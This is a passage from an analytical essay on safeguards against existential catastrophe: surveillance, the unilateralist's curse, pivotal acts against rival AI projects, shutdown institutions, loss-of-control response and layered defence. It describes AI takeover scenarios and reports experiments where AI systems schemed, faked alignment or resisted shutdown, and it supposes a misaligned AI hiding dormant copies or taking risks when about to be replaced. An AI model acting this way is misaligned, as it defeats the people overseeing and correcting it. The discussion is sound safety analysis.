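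To prevent catastrophe for centuries, a world government would have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and hold back any invention that might help a rival. It would want nuclear weapons for itself and powerful AI to analyse surveillance recordings. The essay argues that an AI able to watch everyone and send armed officers would be extremely dangerous. Bostrom acknowledges part of this, warning that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

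Bostrom also writes that effective global governance would make it trivial to deal with dangers such as a safe first strike, because the world body could forbid them. By specifying "effective" governance, he assumes much of what is in doubt. Existing governments have the power to end harmful subsidies for farming and fossil fuels, but many keep them because the beneficiaries are well organised.

Bostrom's low threshold for devastation makes the comparison less favourable to surveillance. Humanity could recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, terrible as that would be, but a worldwide tyranny with perfect surveillance might never end. Someone concerned only with existential risk should therefore weigh the danger of permanent tyranny against only those black balls that could cause permanent ruin.

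### Protective technology

The essay proposes faster invention as an alternative. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems might control bioterrorism without surveillance. If the urn contains an antidote to every black ball, drawing more balls at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time.

This effect is real but probably small. Suppose there are 100 inventions left, including one black ball and its only antidote. If people make them one at a time in random order, the antidote has an even chance of coming first. If they make ten at a time, the chance that the antidote comes before the black ball or in the same batch rises to only 55 per cent.

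Faster progress would also shorten the dangerous period if the black ball came before the defence against it. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year (an invented figure), shortening that period from ten years to five would cut the total risk from 65 per cent to 41 per cent. This assumes that every black ball has a defence, which may not be true, and that the defence works as soon as someone invents it. In practice, a vaccine has to reach billions of people, and an attacker may need to succeed only once before it does.

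The essay is more convincing on the difficulty of choosing which technologies to slow down. Officials may misjudge what is dangerous, and a ban on laser enrichment would mainly stop law-abiding companies from making nuclear fuel, while hostile states carried on. The essay favours government funding for beneficial technology over bans on dangerous technology, but it accepts that modest international policing of the most obvious dangers, such as nuclear weapons, could do some good. This last point is close to Bostrom's practical suggestions.

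### A friendlier world, or better surveillance

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen calls the opposite view the *friendly world hypothesis*. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. The two hypotheses are opposite ends of a range of views. Nielsen thinks many people who work on advanced technology assume the friendly world hypothesis without arguing for it, as he did for most of his life, though he now doubts it.

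Nielsen's best example is an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there, because carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide once it is hot enough, so an inhabitant who learned enough chemistry might be able to set the whole surface alight. He has not done the detailed calculations. The example shows that a long history without disaster is weak evidence of safety if the disaster requires knowledge nobody has had yet.

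Nielsen is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's panopticon and suspects there are alternatives, though he doesn't say which is most promising. He suggests research into *provably beneficial surveillance*, which would detect and suppress catastrophic dangers while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as those people have now. "Provably" refers to very strong safeguards more than to mathematical proof.

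He is somewhat encouraged that technology companies seem to have done little harm with their data. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about a typical citizen. He also observes that most surveillance agencies have little outside oversight and seldom share the work among organisations with different motives, so there should be plenty of room for improvement.

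The comparison with Apple supports only part of Nielsen's proposal. Apple cannot imprison its customers, and they can buy another company's phone. Worldwide surveillance would work only if nobody could opt out and the police acted on the results. Those same features make it dangerous, so the safeguards would have to withstand future governments that wanted to remove them. Nielsen leaves the design of such a system to later work.

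### The unilateralist's curse

Drastic measures can also go wrong when everyone involved means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that affects the others. If they all follow their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, a problem they call the *unilateralist's curse*.

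Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions. The winning bidder is the one who values the item most, and so may well have paid too much. Similarly, the person who acts alone is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

Suppose that ten scientists know how to make a dangerous virus. Publishing the method would do more harm than good, but each has an independent 5 per cent chance of concluding the opposite:

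Chance that someone publishes = 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 40 per cent

| Number of people who could act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

The scientists' judgements would not be fully independent. If they had all read the same misleading study, they would tend to be right or wrong together, which would bring the figure for ten people closer to 5 per cent.

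Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* that would discourage people from acting alone. A group could follow it by sharing evidence before anyone acts, by voting, or by expecting members to defer to the others. In the example, the chance of publication would fall from 40 per cent to about 9 per cent if each scientist needed one colleague to agree, and to about 3 in a million if publication required six votes out of ten.

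Conformity also prevents good actions. Suppose instead that publishing would be beneficial, but each scientist has only a 30 per cent chance of realising it. If each acted alone, at least one would publish 97 per cent of the time. With the six-vote rule, they would publish only 5 per cent of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent has usually been beneficial. People who expose government crimes, for instance, often act against the wishes of everyone around them. The paper also points out that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

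Another reply is that sensible people can correct for the curse themselves. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that being able to act alone does not by itself subject agents to the curse. Those who understand how fallible they are will be more cautious, just as experienced bidders lower their bids. This caution is sensible, but it protects the group only if everyone who could act exercises it.

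The unilateralist's curse is a serious problem for pre-emptive strikes. If several governments could each bomb a suspicious laboratory, the one that attacked would probably be the one that most overestimated the danger. Requiring unanimous consent would create the opposite problem, and Bostrom raised a similar worry in 2002. If ten governments each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a necessary measure, they would block it about 40 per cent of the time. A majority vote would make both mistakes rarer, provided the governments judged the evidence independently and honestly. In practice, however, allies share intelligence, and governments vote partly according to their own interests.

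### When every option breaks a reasonable rule

Suppose that almost anyone could make a virus able to kill billions, and that no vaccine or filter would be ready in time. Governments could monitor everyone's home, though nearly all of those people would be innocent. They could attack a state that refused to monitor its citizens, which would kill people who had no say. They could build shelters for a small minority and leave everyone else outside. Or they could do none of these and risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. What should governments do if every option violates a rule that reasonable people accept?

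In 2002, Bostrom argued that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual prohibition on attacking another state. Many people would accept this in his extreme case but reject it for a 1 per cent risk, and he doesn't say exactly when the prohibition should give way. Others think governments should never do certain things to innocent people, whatever the consequences. That view doesn't remove the dilemma, because a country that vetoes a dangerous rescue plan also exposes other people to harm without their consent.

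Democratic consent would make a coercive measure more legitimate but not voluntary for everyone. A worldwide vote would still leave hundreds of millions of people outvoted, and future generations could not take part. A coalition could at least accept the restrictions it imposed on others and let outsiders examine its evidence.

The outsiders should also check whether the options are as limited as they seem. People who propose a drastic plan may have overlooked a safer one, or may stand to gain power from the emergency. The unilateralist's curse also applies, because the first government to decide that it has no acceptable options left may be the one that has most underestimated its options.

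## Stopping dangerous AI projects or withstanding them

Bostrom's cases for pre-emptive force concern states, but with advanced AI a private company might face the decision first. Many researchers worry about a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If it were *misaligned*, pursuing goals its makers never intended, it might kill everyone. A company that learned to build a safe one would protect the world only from its own mistakes, because other groups could still build unsafe ones.

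If twenty other groups each had an independent 90 per cent chance (an invented figure) of building AI safely, all twenty would succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. This is the main reason active safeguards seem necessary against AI. Refuges seem weaker, since a hostile AI could hunt for the people inside.

### What counts as a pivotal act

People who work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, often discuss the need for a *pivotal act*. The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online reference work, defines this as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Curing cancer doesn't qualify, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

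The entry compares AI development to dealing from a pack of cards in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are disastrous ones. An action would be pivotal if it raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent, but not if it raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent, though that would still be very welcome.

Stopping rival projects is only one of Arbital's examples. Another is an AI that copies the brains of fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving the copies about 27 years to work on alignment for every day outside. This would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, so by the main test it is not an active safeguard. Arbital counts a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, much like the one Bostrom imagined, as only a borderline case.

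"Pivotal" originally covered disasters as well as successes, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events. In debates about strategy it often means, more narrowly, using a powerful AI to shut down every rival project. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a forum post that traces the term to 2015, objects to its looser use for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. One reader replied that a delay could still be pivotal if somebody had a plan to finish the remaining work in that time.

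### The argument that no weak act is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on alignment for longer than most AI companies have existed. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that nobody has found a pivotal act that a weak AI could perform because there isn't one. "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work. His argument runs roughly as follows:

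1. Suitable computer chips are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Two years after one group can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to.
2. At least one of them will do it unless something stops them all.
3. People can't stop them unaided, because the groups that refuse to stop are about as capable as the people who oppose them.
4. Stopping them therefore takes an AI that can do things its makers could not have worked out for themselves.
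5. An AI that capable is not *passively safe*, by which he means harmless because it is too weak to do much damage.

Yudkowsky writes that a sponge is passively safe, but that building one doesn't prevent anyone else from destroying the world. He compares an AI strong enough for a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its safety features keep working. His usual example of such an act is an AI destroying all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train large AI systems. He doesn't advocate this, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would need.

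The figures of two years and five groups are guesses and depend on how easily people can get chips. Yudkowsky accepts that the time limit would disappear if both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He thinks restraint by the leading developers alone would only postpone the disaster.

The claim that people can't stop these groups unaided looks weaker, because it treats their opponents' political strength as fixed. A frightening accident or a convincing demonstration could change what governments are willing to do. Researchers have sometimes turned against a technology before anyone built it, as those who warned about mirror bacteria did. But that was easier than stopping AI would be, because no company was making money from mirror bacteria.

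Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can build an AI that is powerful in one narrow field and weak in all others, because the best methods for solving useful problems also solve dangerous ones. In his example, an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

Even if all five steps are right, a strong AI might still be safe, but its safety would have to come from something other than weakness, such as well-chosen goals or reliable limits on what it can do. Yudkowsky thinks developers are far from achieving this and would have to succeed the first time, since a serious failure would leave nobody to try again.

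Another objection is that safety may not require a single decisive act. A critic of the post about the term's meaning pointed out that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe through many layers of protection that each stop some failures from spreading. Another reader replied that AI would destroy the world by default, and that no smooth process leads to safety unless someone does something large.

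Both positions are partly right. As an invented example, suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year, and ten independent measures each cut that chance by 30 per cent. The annual risk would fall to about 0.3 per cent, but if it stayed there for a century, the total risk would still be about 25 per cent. Layers of protection can give people much more time to deal with the danger, but people still have to use that time to end it.

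### Critch's objections to acting alone

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that someone would eventually build an unsafe AI if the world allowed it. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he denies that the first company with a safe AI should therefore shut down the others by force. His main concern is that such a plan would do harm years before anyone could carry it out.

A company with this plan would have to hire people willing to attack other companies' property. Its staff would find it hard to cooperate honestly with outsiders, and as their numbers grew, they would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a rival could stop them. Competitors would learn of the plan from former employees, fear for their own safety, and take more risks to finish first. The unilateralist's curse adds to the danger, since the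 company that acts is likely to be the one that most overestimates how safe its AI is.

Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI companies planning to do it. He also thinks a company will probably develop surprising abilities well before it has AGI, and could show them to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those people could then help regulate the technology.

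Some readers found this too hopeful. One wrote that people who favour a pivotal act have considered governments but expect them not to act, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The real disagreement seems to be about whether governments will act. Critch's account of what happens inside a company with aggressive plans is persuasive, but someone who thought extinction was otherwise nearly certain might accept all the harms he describes.

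In a second reply, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) distinguishes an outcome from the process that produces it. Many states and companies could each contribute to a large change without any one of them carrying out a pivotal act. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can disable any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. It resembles Drexler's active shield, applied to computers. A single company that imposed this system on everyone would cause alarm. If states and companies designed and installed its parts separately, the change would be gradual and they could correct mistakes along the way.

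In a comment on Critch's post, Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the example of destroying GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that a proposal can sound milder just because it is vague.

He is right that spreading the work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion, since a coalition would treat a country that rejects the monitoring the same way a company would. But a coalition has to persuade more people first, so more people have a chance to notice an error. The dispute is also partly about words. Arbital's definition doesn't specify how many people must take part in a pivotal act, so a successful process of the kind Critch describes might well qualify.

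Other readers argued that software that looks for rogue AI would be hard to secure. Engineers can make a simple computer very hard to attack if its program never changes and it accepts few inputs, but this software must take in huge amounts of information and receive frequent updates, both of which give an attacker a way in. It would also raise false alarms, which would be especially dangerous if they led one country to disable computers in another.

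### Who should be able to shut AI down

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had already described institutions that might take on this kind of work. An *existential safety system* is a partly autonomous organisation, made up of people, automated tools or both, that exists mainly to protect public safety on a scale relevant to existential risk. They give four examples of what one might do:

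- watch the world's factories for signs that some group could soon build a destructive technology
- forecast hazardous inventions
- predict catastrophic conflicts between states, companies or AI systems
- help to issue shutdown commands to powerful automated systems

Issuing shutdown commands is the only task that acts on a hazard. The others produce warnings, which both active and passive safeguards could use. Critch and Krueger suggest that some government agencies may already count as existential safety systems, with or without AI.

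They also want several groups to share control of powerful AI. A group that can influence another group's system has less reason to race to build its own. A joint committee should also give more weight to safety than any one member would, because each group might be willing to endanger the public for a cause only it cares about, but a disaster would harm them all.

One suggestion is to let any member of a diverse committee start a shutdown. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five members independently has a 60 per cent chance of recognising a real danger and a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. At least one member would respond to a real danger 99 per cent of the time, but the committee would also shut down a safe system 23 per cent of the time. Those false alarms may be acceptable if each one wastes a day's work, but they would be very harmful if each one cut off a city's water.

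Critch and Krueger point out that a command that is safe to give one AI system may be dangerous to give many. A hospital can manage if one doctor takes a day off sick, but not if they all do. A partial shutdown can be worse than none. If air traffic controllers went on strike, for example, pilots who took off would be in more danger than those who stayed on the ground. Under joint control, members may assume that someone else is watching for danger, adopt the same mistaken view, or use their combined power against outsiders.

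### Who acts, and who has agreed

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed several less drastic ways to stop dangerous AI projects. These proposals differ most in who would act and who would have a say.

**Controls on chips.** Large AI systems need great numbers of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make, so governments can track chips more easily than ideas. MIRI considers chip controls a promising way to limit AI while the supply chain remains this narrow, but expects them to become much less useful if more factories open. Better algorithms would also weaken them. If training a dangerous AI took 10,000 chips today and researchers halved that number every year (both figures are invented), about ten chips would be enough after ten years, and inspectors would have to search ordinary offices. A country may also restrict chip exports to get ahead in an AI race rather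 than to stop it.

**An agreed halt.** MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that countries first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to find dangerous AI projects anywhere and shut them down. MIRI thinks countries could start on it before agreeing that a halt is necessary, since it might take years to set up and most people would want the option.

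A disaster that fell short of extinction might then lead to a short pause, though MIRI warns that there may be no such disaster to learn from. A long-term halt would follow while researchers learned how to control advanced AI, but narrow systems for biology and medicine could continue. To keep dangerous AI from becoming cheap, MIRI would also restrict the publication of some algorithms and steer key researchers towards safer work. This plan doesn't require powerful AI. It comes close to the worldwide halt in hardware and software that Yudkowsky said in 2022 was the only thing that would lift the time limit.

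States that joined a halt would have consented to it, but MIRI says the halt must be global and enforceable, so the signatories would eventually have to deal with states that refused. A system able to find every forbidden project for decades could also help a government find its opponents. MIRI considers this risk relatively low if many countries build the off switch together, and much higher if one country has already gained a decisive lead in AI. This assessment is plausible for the system's early years, but less informative about the risk fifty years later, when different people may run the inspectorate.

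**Threatened sabotage.** In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff in which any state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat could keep AI development at a tolerable level without a world authority or much trust between states.

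Stopping a rival's dangerous AI project would depend on detecting it. A missile launch is obvious, whereas an AI project becomes dangerous gradually and perhaps in secret. For illustration, a country with a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a hidden project would have about a 72 per cent chance of discovering it within a year, but only 47 per cent within six months. MIRI adds that sabotage could start a war, and that countries might still build dangerous systems for economic reasons even if they stopped competing for military advantage. Agreements to allow monitoring would help, and MIRI compares them to past treaties that limited nuclear weapons and battleships. But countries that could agree to monitoring might also be able to agree to a halt.

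**Pacing by companies.** In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to a report by the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Evaluators may notice a danger sooner, but they don't slow down a company that hasn't agreed to act on their findings. Coordinating the pace would be more effective but harder to arrange, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rival firms.

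| Proposal | Who acts | Who has consented | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcible shutdown by one company | The first company with a powerful AI | Nobody else | A misaligned AI, or rivals who act first |
| Controls on chips | Governments of countries that make or buy chips | Those governments, but not foreign customers | New factories, or algorithms that need fewer chips |
| Agreed halt | States that sign | Those states, but not the ones that refuse | Secret projects, or a major power that stays out |
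| Threatened sabotage | Rival states | Nobody | Late discovery, or a war |
| Pacing by companies | AI companies | Each company for itself | Competitors who carry on |

### Making society harder to overpower

If all these measures fail, people will have to live through an incident with an AI that nobody controls. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out how they might prepare. It follows the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* in defining "loss of control" as cases where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

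Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental incidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. These would work like the ones that suspend trading when share prices fall too quickly. An AI that deliberately resists control would adapt to whatever people did, so he recommends that officials escalate in stages and keep each restriction in place until they are sure the threat has gone. The measures would range from ones affecting a single data centre to shutting down power and industry over large areas, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

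These responses are active safeguards. Gruetzemacher's term *resilience* covers both active and passive ones. Part of it is designing equipment that a clever AI can't take over. Power stations, for example, could keep physical shutdown controls that no computer can override, and robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation. The aim is to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not get round, so that people never have to outthink it. He acknowledges that experts would need to compile and keep updating a long list of such precautions, and that it's unclear which organisation could manage this.

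The other part is passive and consists of food reserves, medical supplies and backup power that would help people survive the shutdown itself. Gruetzemacher argues that these supplies would also make a shutdown more likely when the world needs one, because leaders who expect it to kill huge numbers of people may hesitate until it is too late.

Suppose that leaders want to minimise deaths and that a shutdown is certain to work. They should order one when:

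Chance that the AI will kill everyone > deaths from the shutdown ÷ deaths if the AI succeeds

Passive safeguards can make active ones easier to justify. In an invented example, if a shutdown would kill 400 million out of 8 billion people, the threshold for justifying it is 5 per cent. If reserves cut the toll to 40 million, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent.

Gruetzemacher doesn't dwell on the danger of acting on a false alarm. By the same figures, leaders who acted on a 0.5 per cent chance would be wrong 199 times out of 200, and each mistake would kill 40 million people. Reserves should therefore come with better ways to tell a real emergency from a false one. Gruetzemacher says the most drastic measures require very reliable verification, but he leaves the methods for detecting and verifying an incident to other work.

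Reserves, including food, may also have to last longer than a few weeks. An AI could hide dormant copies of itself that could restart when networks came back, so officials might have to keep systems disconnected until they had cleaned or replaced them.

Gruetzemacher hopes that strong defences would deter a misaligned AI, because it could no longer be confident of success. This could work on an AI that weighs its chances carefully and would lose little by waiting. But he also notes that an AI about to be replaced by a newer model might take large risks. Such an AI might prefer a small chance of success to none.

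Resilience can prevent extinction even when it doesn't prevent a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that severe harm and extinction need separate explanations. People live in many places and circumstances, so an argument that AI would kill everyone has to show why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Stored food and independent power supplies make each of those failures less likely. They would be little use against permanent disempowerment, in which people hand so many decisions to AI that they have no realistic way to take them back, because there might be no attack to survive. Keeping the skills, legal powers and manual controls needed to run things without AI would help more.

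Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants inventors to strengthen society's defences well before any emergency. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called this "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He favours technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over them, such as clean indoor air, rapid vaccines, secure software and better ways to check claims online. Some are active by the main test and others passive, but none requires a world authority.

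Buterin, a leading advocate of defensive technology, also wants the option of an active measure that affects everybody. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested a fallback in case legal liability for AI companies proved too weak. Large-scale AI hardware would need new permission from international bodies every week, so that these bodies could cut the world's computing power by at least 90 per cent for a year or two.

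### Can defence keep up with attack?

All of this matters less if safe AI systems can protect people from unsafe ones. Yudkowsky assumes that a single unsafe system could destroy the world, however many safe ones there were. A reader of Critch's first post questioned this, suggesting that a company with a safe AI could use it to develop vaccines, deter attacks and help rivals reach agreements, and that its profits and research might keep it ahead. On this view, the company would not have to shut down anyone who hadn't attacked.

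In the most optimistic version of this argument, trustworthy AI systems would run most of the world's industry, so a newcomer with equally good software would have far less computing power, equipment and money. The defenders could find and repair most weaknesses in important software before a small group discovered them. They could also watch for new diseases everywhere and protect buildings against them.

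Pessimists reply that defenders have to protect everything because an attacker can choose the weakest point. Suppose most forms of attack must get past three independent layers of defence, each of which stops 90 per cent of attempts. Only one in 1,000 of these attempts would succeed. But if one form of attack faces only one layer, one in ten of those attempts would succeed, and a capable attacker would choose it. Defenders also have to obey the law, so they need permission to enter other people's computers or change their buildings, whereas a hostile AI could steal money and equipment. However, defenders can work openly with the police, hospitals and electricity companies.

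The balance probably differs between fields. In computer security, defenders can repair a fault once and send the fix to millions of machines, and they can replace the most important systems with simple ones that accept few outside commands. Defence is harder in biology. MIRI doubts that defensive technology can cope with AI-assisted biological weapons, because they are easier to make than to defend against. But MIRI describes "defensive acceleration" as developing advanced military weapons for defence, which is much narrower than Buterin's meaning. Its objection applies less clearly to air filters and protective equipment, which don't have to be redesigned for each new pathogen.

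Recent evidence on biological defence is mixed. Defence worked as intended in 2025, when defenders quickly repaired DNA screening software after AI-redesigned proteins had got past it, but the people who found the flaw were on the defenders' side and gave them time to fix it. Other difficulties, such as the gaps in the American screening rules and the disappointing trial of air filters in care homes, have little to do with who has the better AI. An AI could quickly design a better filter, but people would still have to pay for it, install it and tolerate its noise.

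The evidence about AI systems themselves is more worrying. Gruetzemacher cites experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which AI systems schemed, pretended to share their developers' goals or resisted being shut down. He also points to unplanned coordination among AI agents in January 2026, involving the agent software OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for agents. These cases make loss of control more believable, but they don't show that such systems could defeat prepared defenders. Nobody has tested defences against an AI much more capable than the people who built them.

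Speed may matter as much as the balance in any one field. The reader who doubted that a single unsafe AI would be enough to destroy the world also conceded that caution takes time and money. A company that tests each system thoroughly might start with the strongest AI and then fall behind one that doesn't. The most capable defenders would then no longer be the careful ones. Outsiders could help by giving careful companies more money or computing power, or by slowing the others down, though the latter is an active measure.

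## How to divide effort between the two kinds

A government that can't afford all of these safeguards may have to choose between a food reserve and an asteroid interceptor, or between air filters and a treaty. The exchange ratio is little help here, because most hazards have no attacker whose costs could be compared with the defender's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest comparing measures by how many times each could halve the chance of extinction.

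### Three layers of defence

In their model, a danger must get through three layers of defence to cause extinction. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting, and *response* stops it from becoming global. *Resilience* stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving the survivors unable to recover. The chance of extinction is then:

Chance of extinction = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe in a given period, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

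Suppose that engineered viruses have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, that half of such catastrophes would become global, and that 2 per cent of the global ones would kill everyone (all invented):

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.001

Halving any of the three numbers halves the chance of extinction, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Police work that cut the first number from 10 to 5 per cent would therefore reduce that chance as much as refuges that cut the last from 2 to 1 per cent. The police work would also save people from outbreaks that fall short of extinction, which is a large advantage for anyone who cares about more than extinction.

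Each layer can contain both active and passive measures.

| Layer | Active measures | Passive measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Deflecting an asteroid, screening DNA orders | Hardening electricity grids against solar flares |
| Response | Stamping out an outbreak | Giving essential workers respirators |
| Resilience | Survivors destroying the last sources of a pathogen | Refuges, food reserves |

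Most prevention is active, because the surest way to avoid a catastrophe is to deal with its source. By the time resilience is needed, the hazard has usually spread too far for anyone to stop it, so most resilience is passive. Planners who neglect either kind of safeguard are therefore likely to leave prevention or resilience weak.

### Why a large budget should cover every layer

The cheapest improvements to any layer usually come first. Suppose that the first halving in each layer costs $1 billion and that each further halving there costs twice as much as the one before. A government with $7 billion could halve one factor three times, for $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion. That would reduce the 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction to 1 in 8,000. For the same money, it could halve all three factors once and two of them a second time. Those five halvings would reduce the chance to 1 in 32,000.

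The government should buy the cheapest halving still available. This doesn't mean spending equal amounts on each layer, because prices differ between them. Suppose the first halving costs $1 billion in prevention and $8 billion in resilience, and each further halving costs twice as much as the last. The government should then halve the prevention factor three times before it spends anything on resilience.

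Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two exceptions to spreading the money. First, a layer that is almost certain to fail may be too expensive to improve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so they would spend on deflection and food production but not on containing the damage. Second, a small budget may run out before the best layer becomes expensive to improve further. In the example above, a foundation with $1 billion could pay for only one halving, and splitting the money three ways might achieve nothing.

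Founders Pledge, which advises donors, searched a database of grants and found that at most one-thirtieth of charitable funding for nuclear weapons issues went to work that would help after the first nuclear strike. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, thought even that figure was too high. This work included missile defence and attempts to keep a small nuclear war from growing, so civil defence and emergency food received only part of the money.

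The figures leave out governments, some of which plan extensively for fighting a nuclear war. Donors may also have good reasons to avoid this work, for instance if nothing could limit a war once it had started. Founders Pledge replies that nobody knows whether this is true, because the world has little experience of nuclear war. Acton's explanation is that people on the left don't want to suggest that anyone could control a nuclear war, while people on the right fear looking like Dr Strangelove, the mad strategist of the 1964 film. If he is right, some of the cheap halvings are probably still available.

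### When the layers fail together

The formula can mislead by making three mediocre defences look very strong. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques for making AI safe, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion times. If the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, they fail together one time in ten, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

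Existential safeguards may be exposed to the same problem. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a world war, during which each of the three layers would fail 90 per cent of the time, and that in peacetime each would fail only 10 per cent of the time (all invented). Averaged over war and peace, each layer fails 18 per cent of the time. Multiplying the averages gives a 0.6 per cent chance that all three fail:

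0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.006

The true figure is more than twelve times higher:

(0.1 × 0.9<sup>3</sup>) + (0.9 × 0.1<sup>3</sup>) = 0.074

The three-layer formula is still correct, because g and e are the chances that the later layers fail once the earlier ones have. It is a mistake to estimate them from ordinary conditions. In this example, halving the chance of war would halve the danger, while halving one layer's peacetime failures would hardly change it.

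Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions that weaken several defences *risk factors*. Regional wars are one, because they make it harder for countries to cooperate even if the fighting never spreads. A disaster can also be a risk factor, so two catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two airliners on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the crowding prevented the airport from using separate routes for taxiing.

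Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques with seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. One is people's unwillingness to accept a "safety tax", the cost or loss of performance that comes with making a system safe. The same unwillingness could defeat asteroid surveys, DNA screening and grain reserves, so adding more safeguards that share this weakness would not help much.

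They recommend prioritizing safeguards that fail in different circumstances from existing ones, even if the new safeguards are less reliable. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding one that fails 5 per cent of the time, and only when the first also fails, leaves a 5 per cent chance that both fail. Adding an independent safeguard that fails 30 per cent of the time leaves a 3 per cent chance.

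Active and passive measures are worth combining because a fault in one need not affect the other. A fault in a spacecraft, for example, doesn't spoil stored grain. But the two kinds can share a weakness. If astronomers miss an asteroid, governments can neither deflect it nor evacuate the place where it will land. A food reserve would still be available, because it is kept in place without waiting for a warning. Planners should therefore mix the two kinds and also check that their safeguards don't all depend on the same warning.

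Founders Pledge similarly recommends that donors combine strategies that are likely to succeed in different circumstances. For example, if nuclear deterrence proves less reliable than its supporters hope, work that depends on it will be worth less, but food reserves will be worth more because war will be more likely.

Strengthening one defence may not reduce the risk from an enemy who can choose the weakest point. Suppose a group could spread a pathogen through air or food, and each method had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. Air filters that halved the chance for the airborne method would not reduce the danger if the group switched to food.

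The three-layer formula also covers only extinction, not a permanent world tyranny. One could adapt it by multiplying the chances that a tyranny arises, that it takes over the world and that it never ends. A surveillance system that halved a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would increase existential risk overall if it added a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanent tyranny.

### When a safeguard adds danger

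Active measures often carry a *backfire risk*, the chance that a safeguard itself causes or worsens a catastrophe. Like a pre-emptive strike, any safeguard must therefore remove more risk than it adds.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán allows for measures that increase risk by letting the share of risk a measure removes be negative. His example is an action that contributes to political instability and so makes nuclear war more likely. Misuse of asteroid deflection would count as added risk in the same way.

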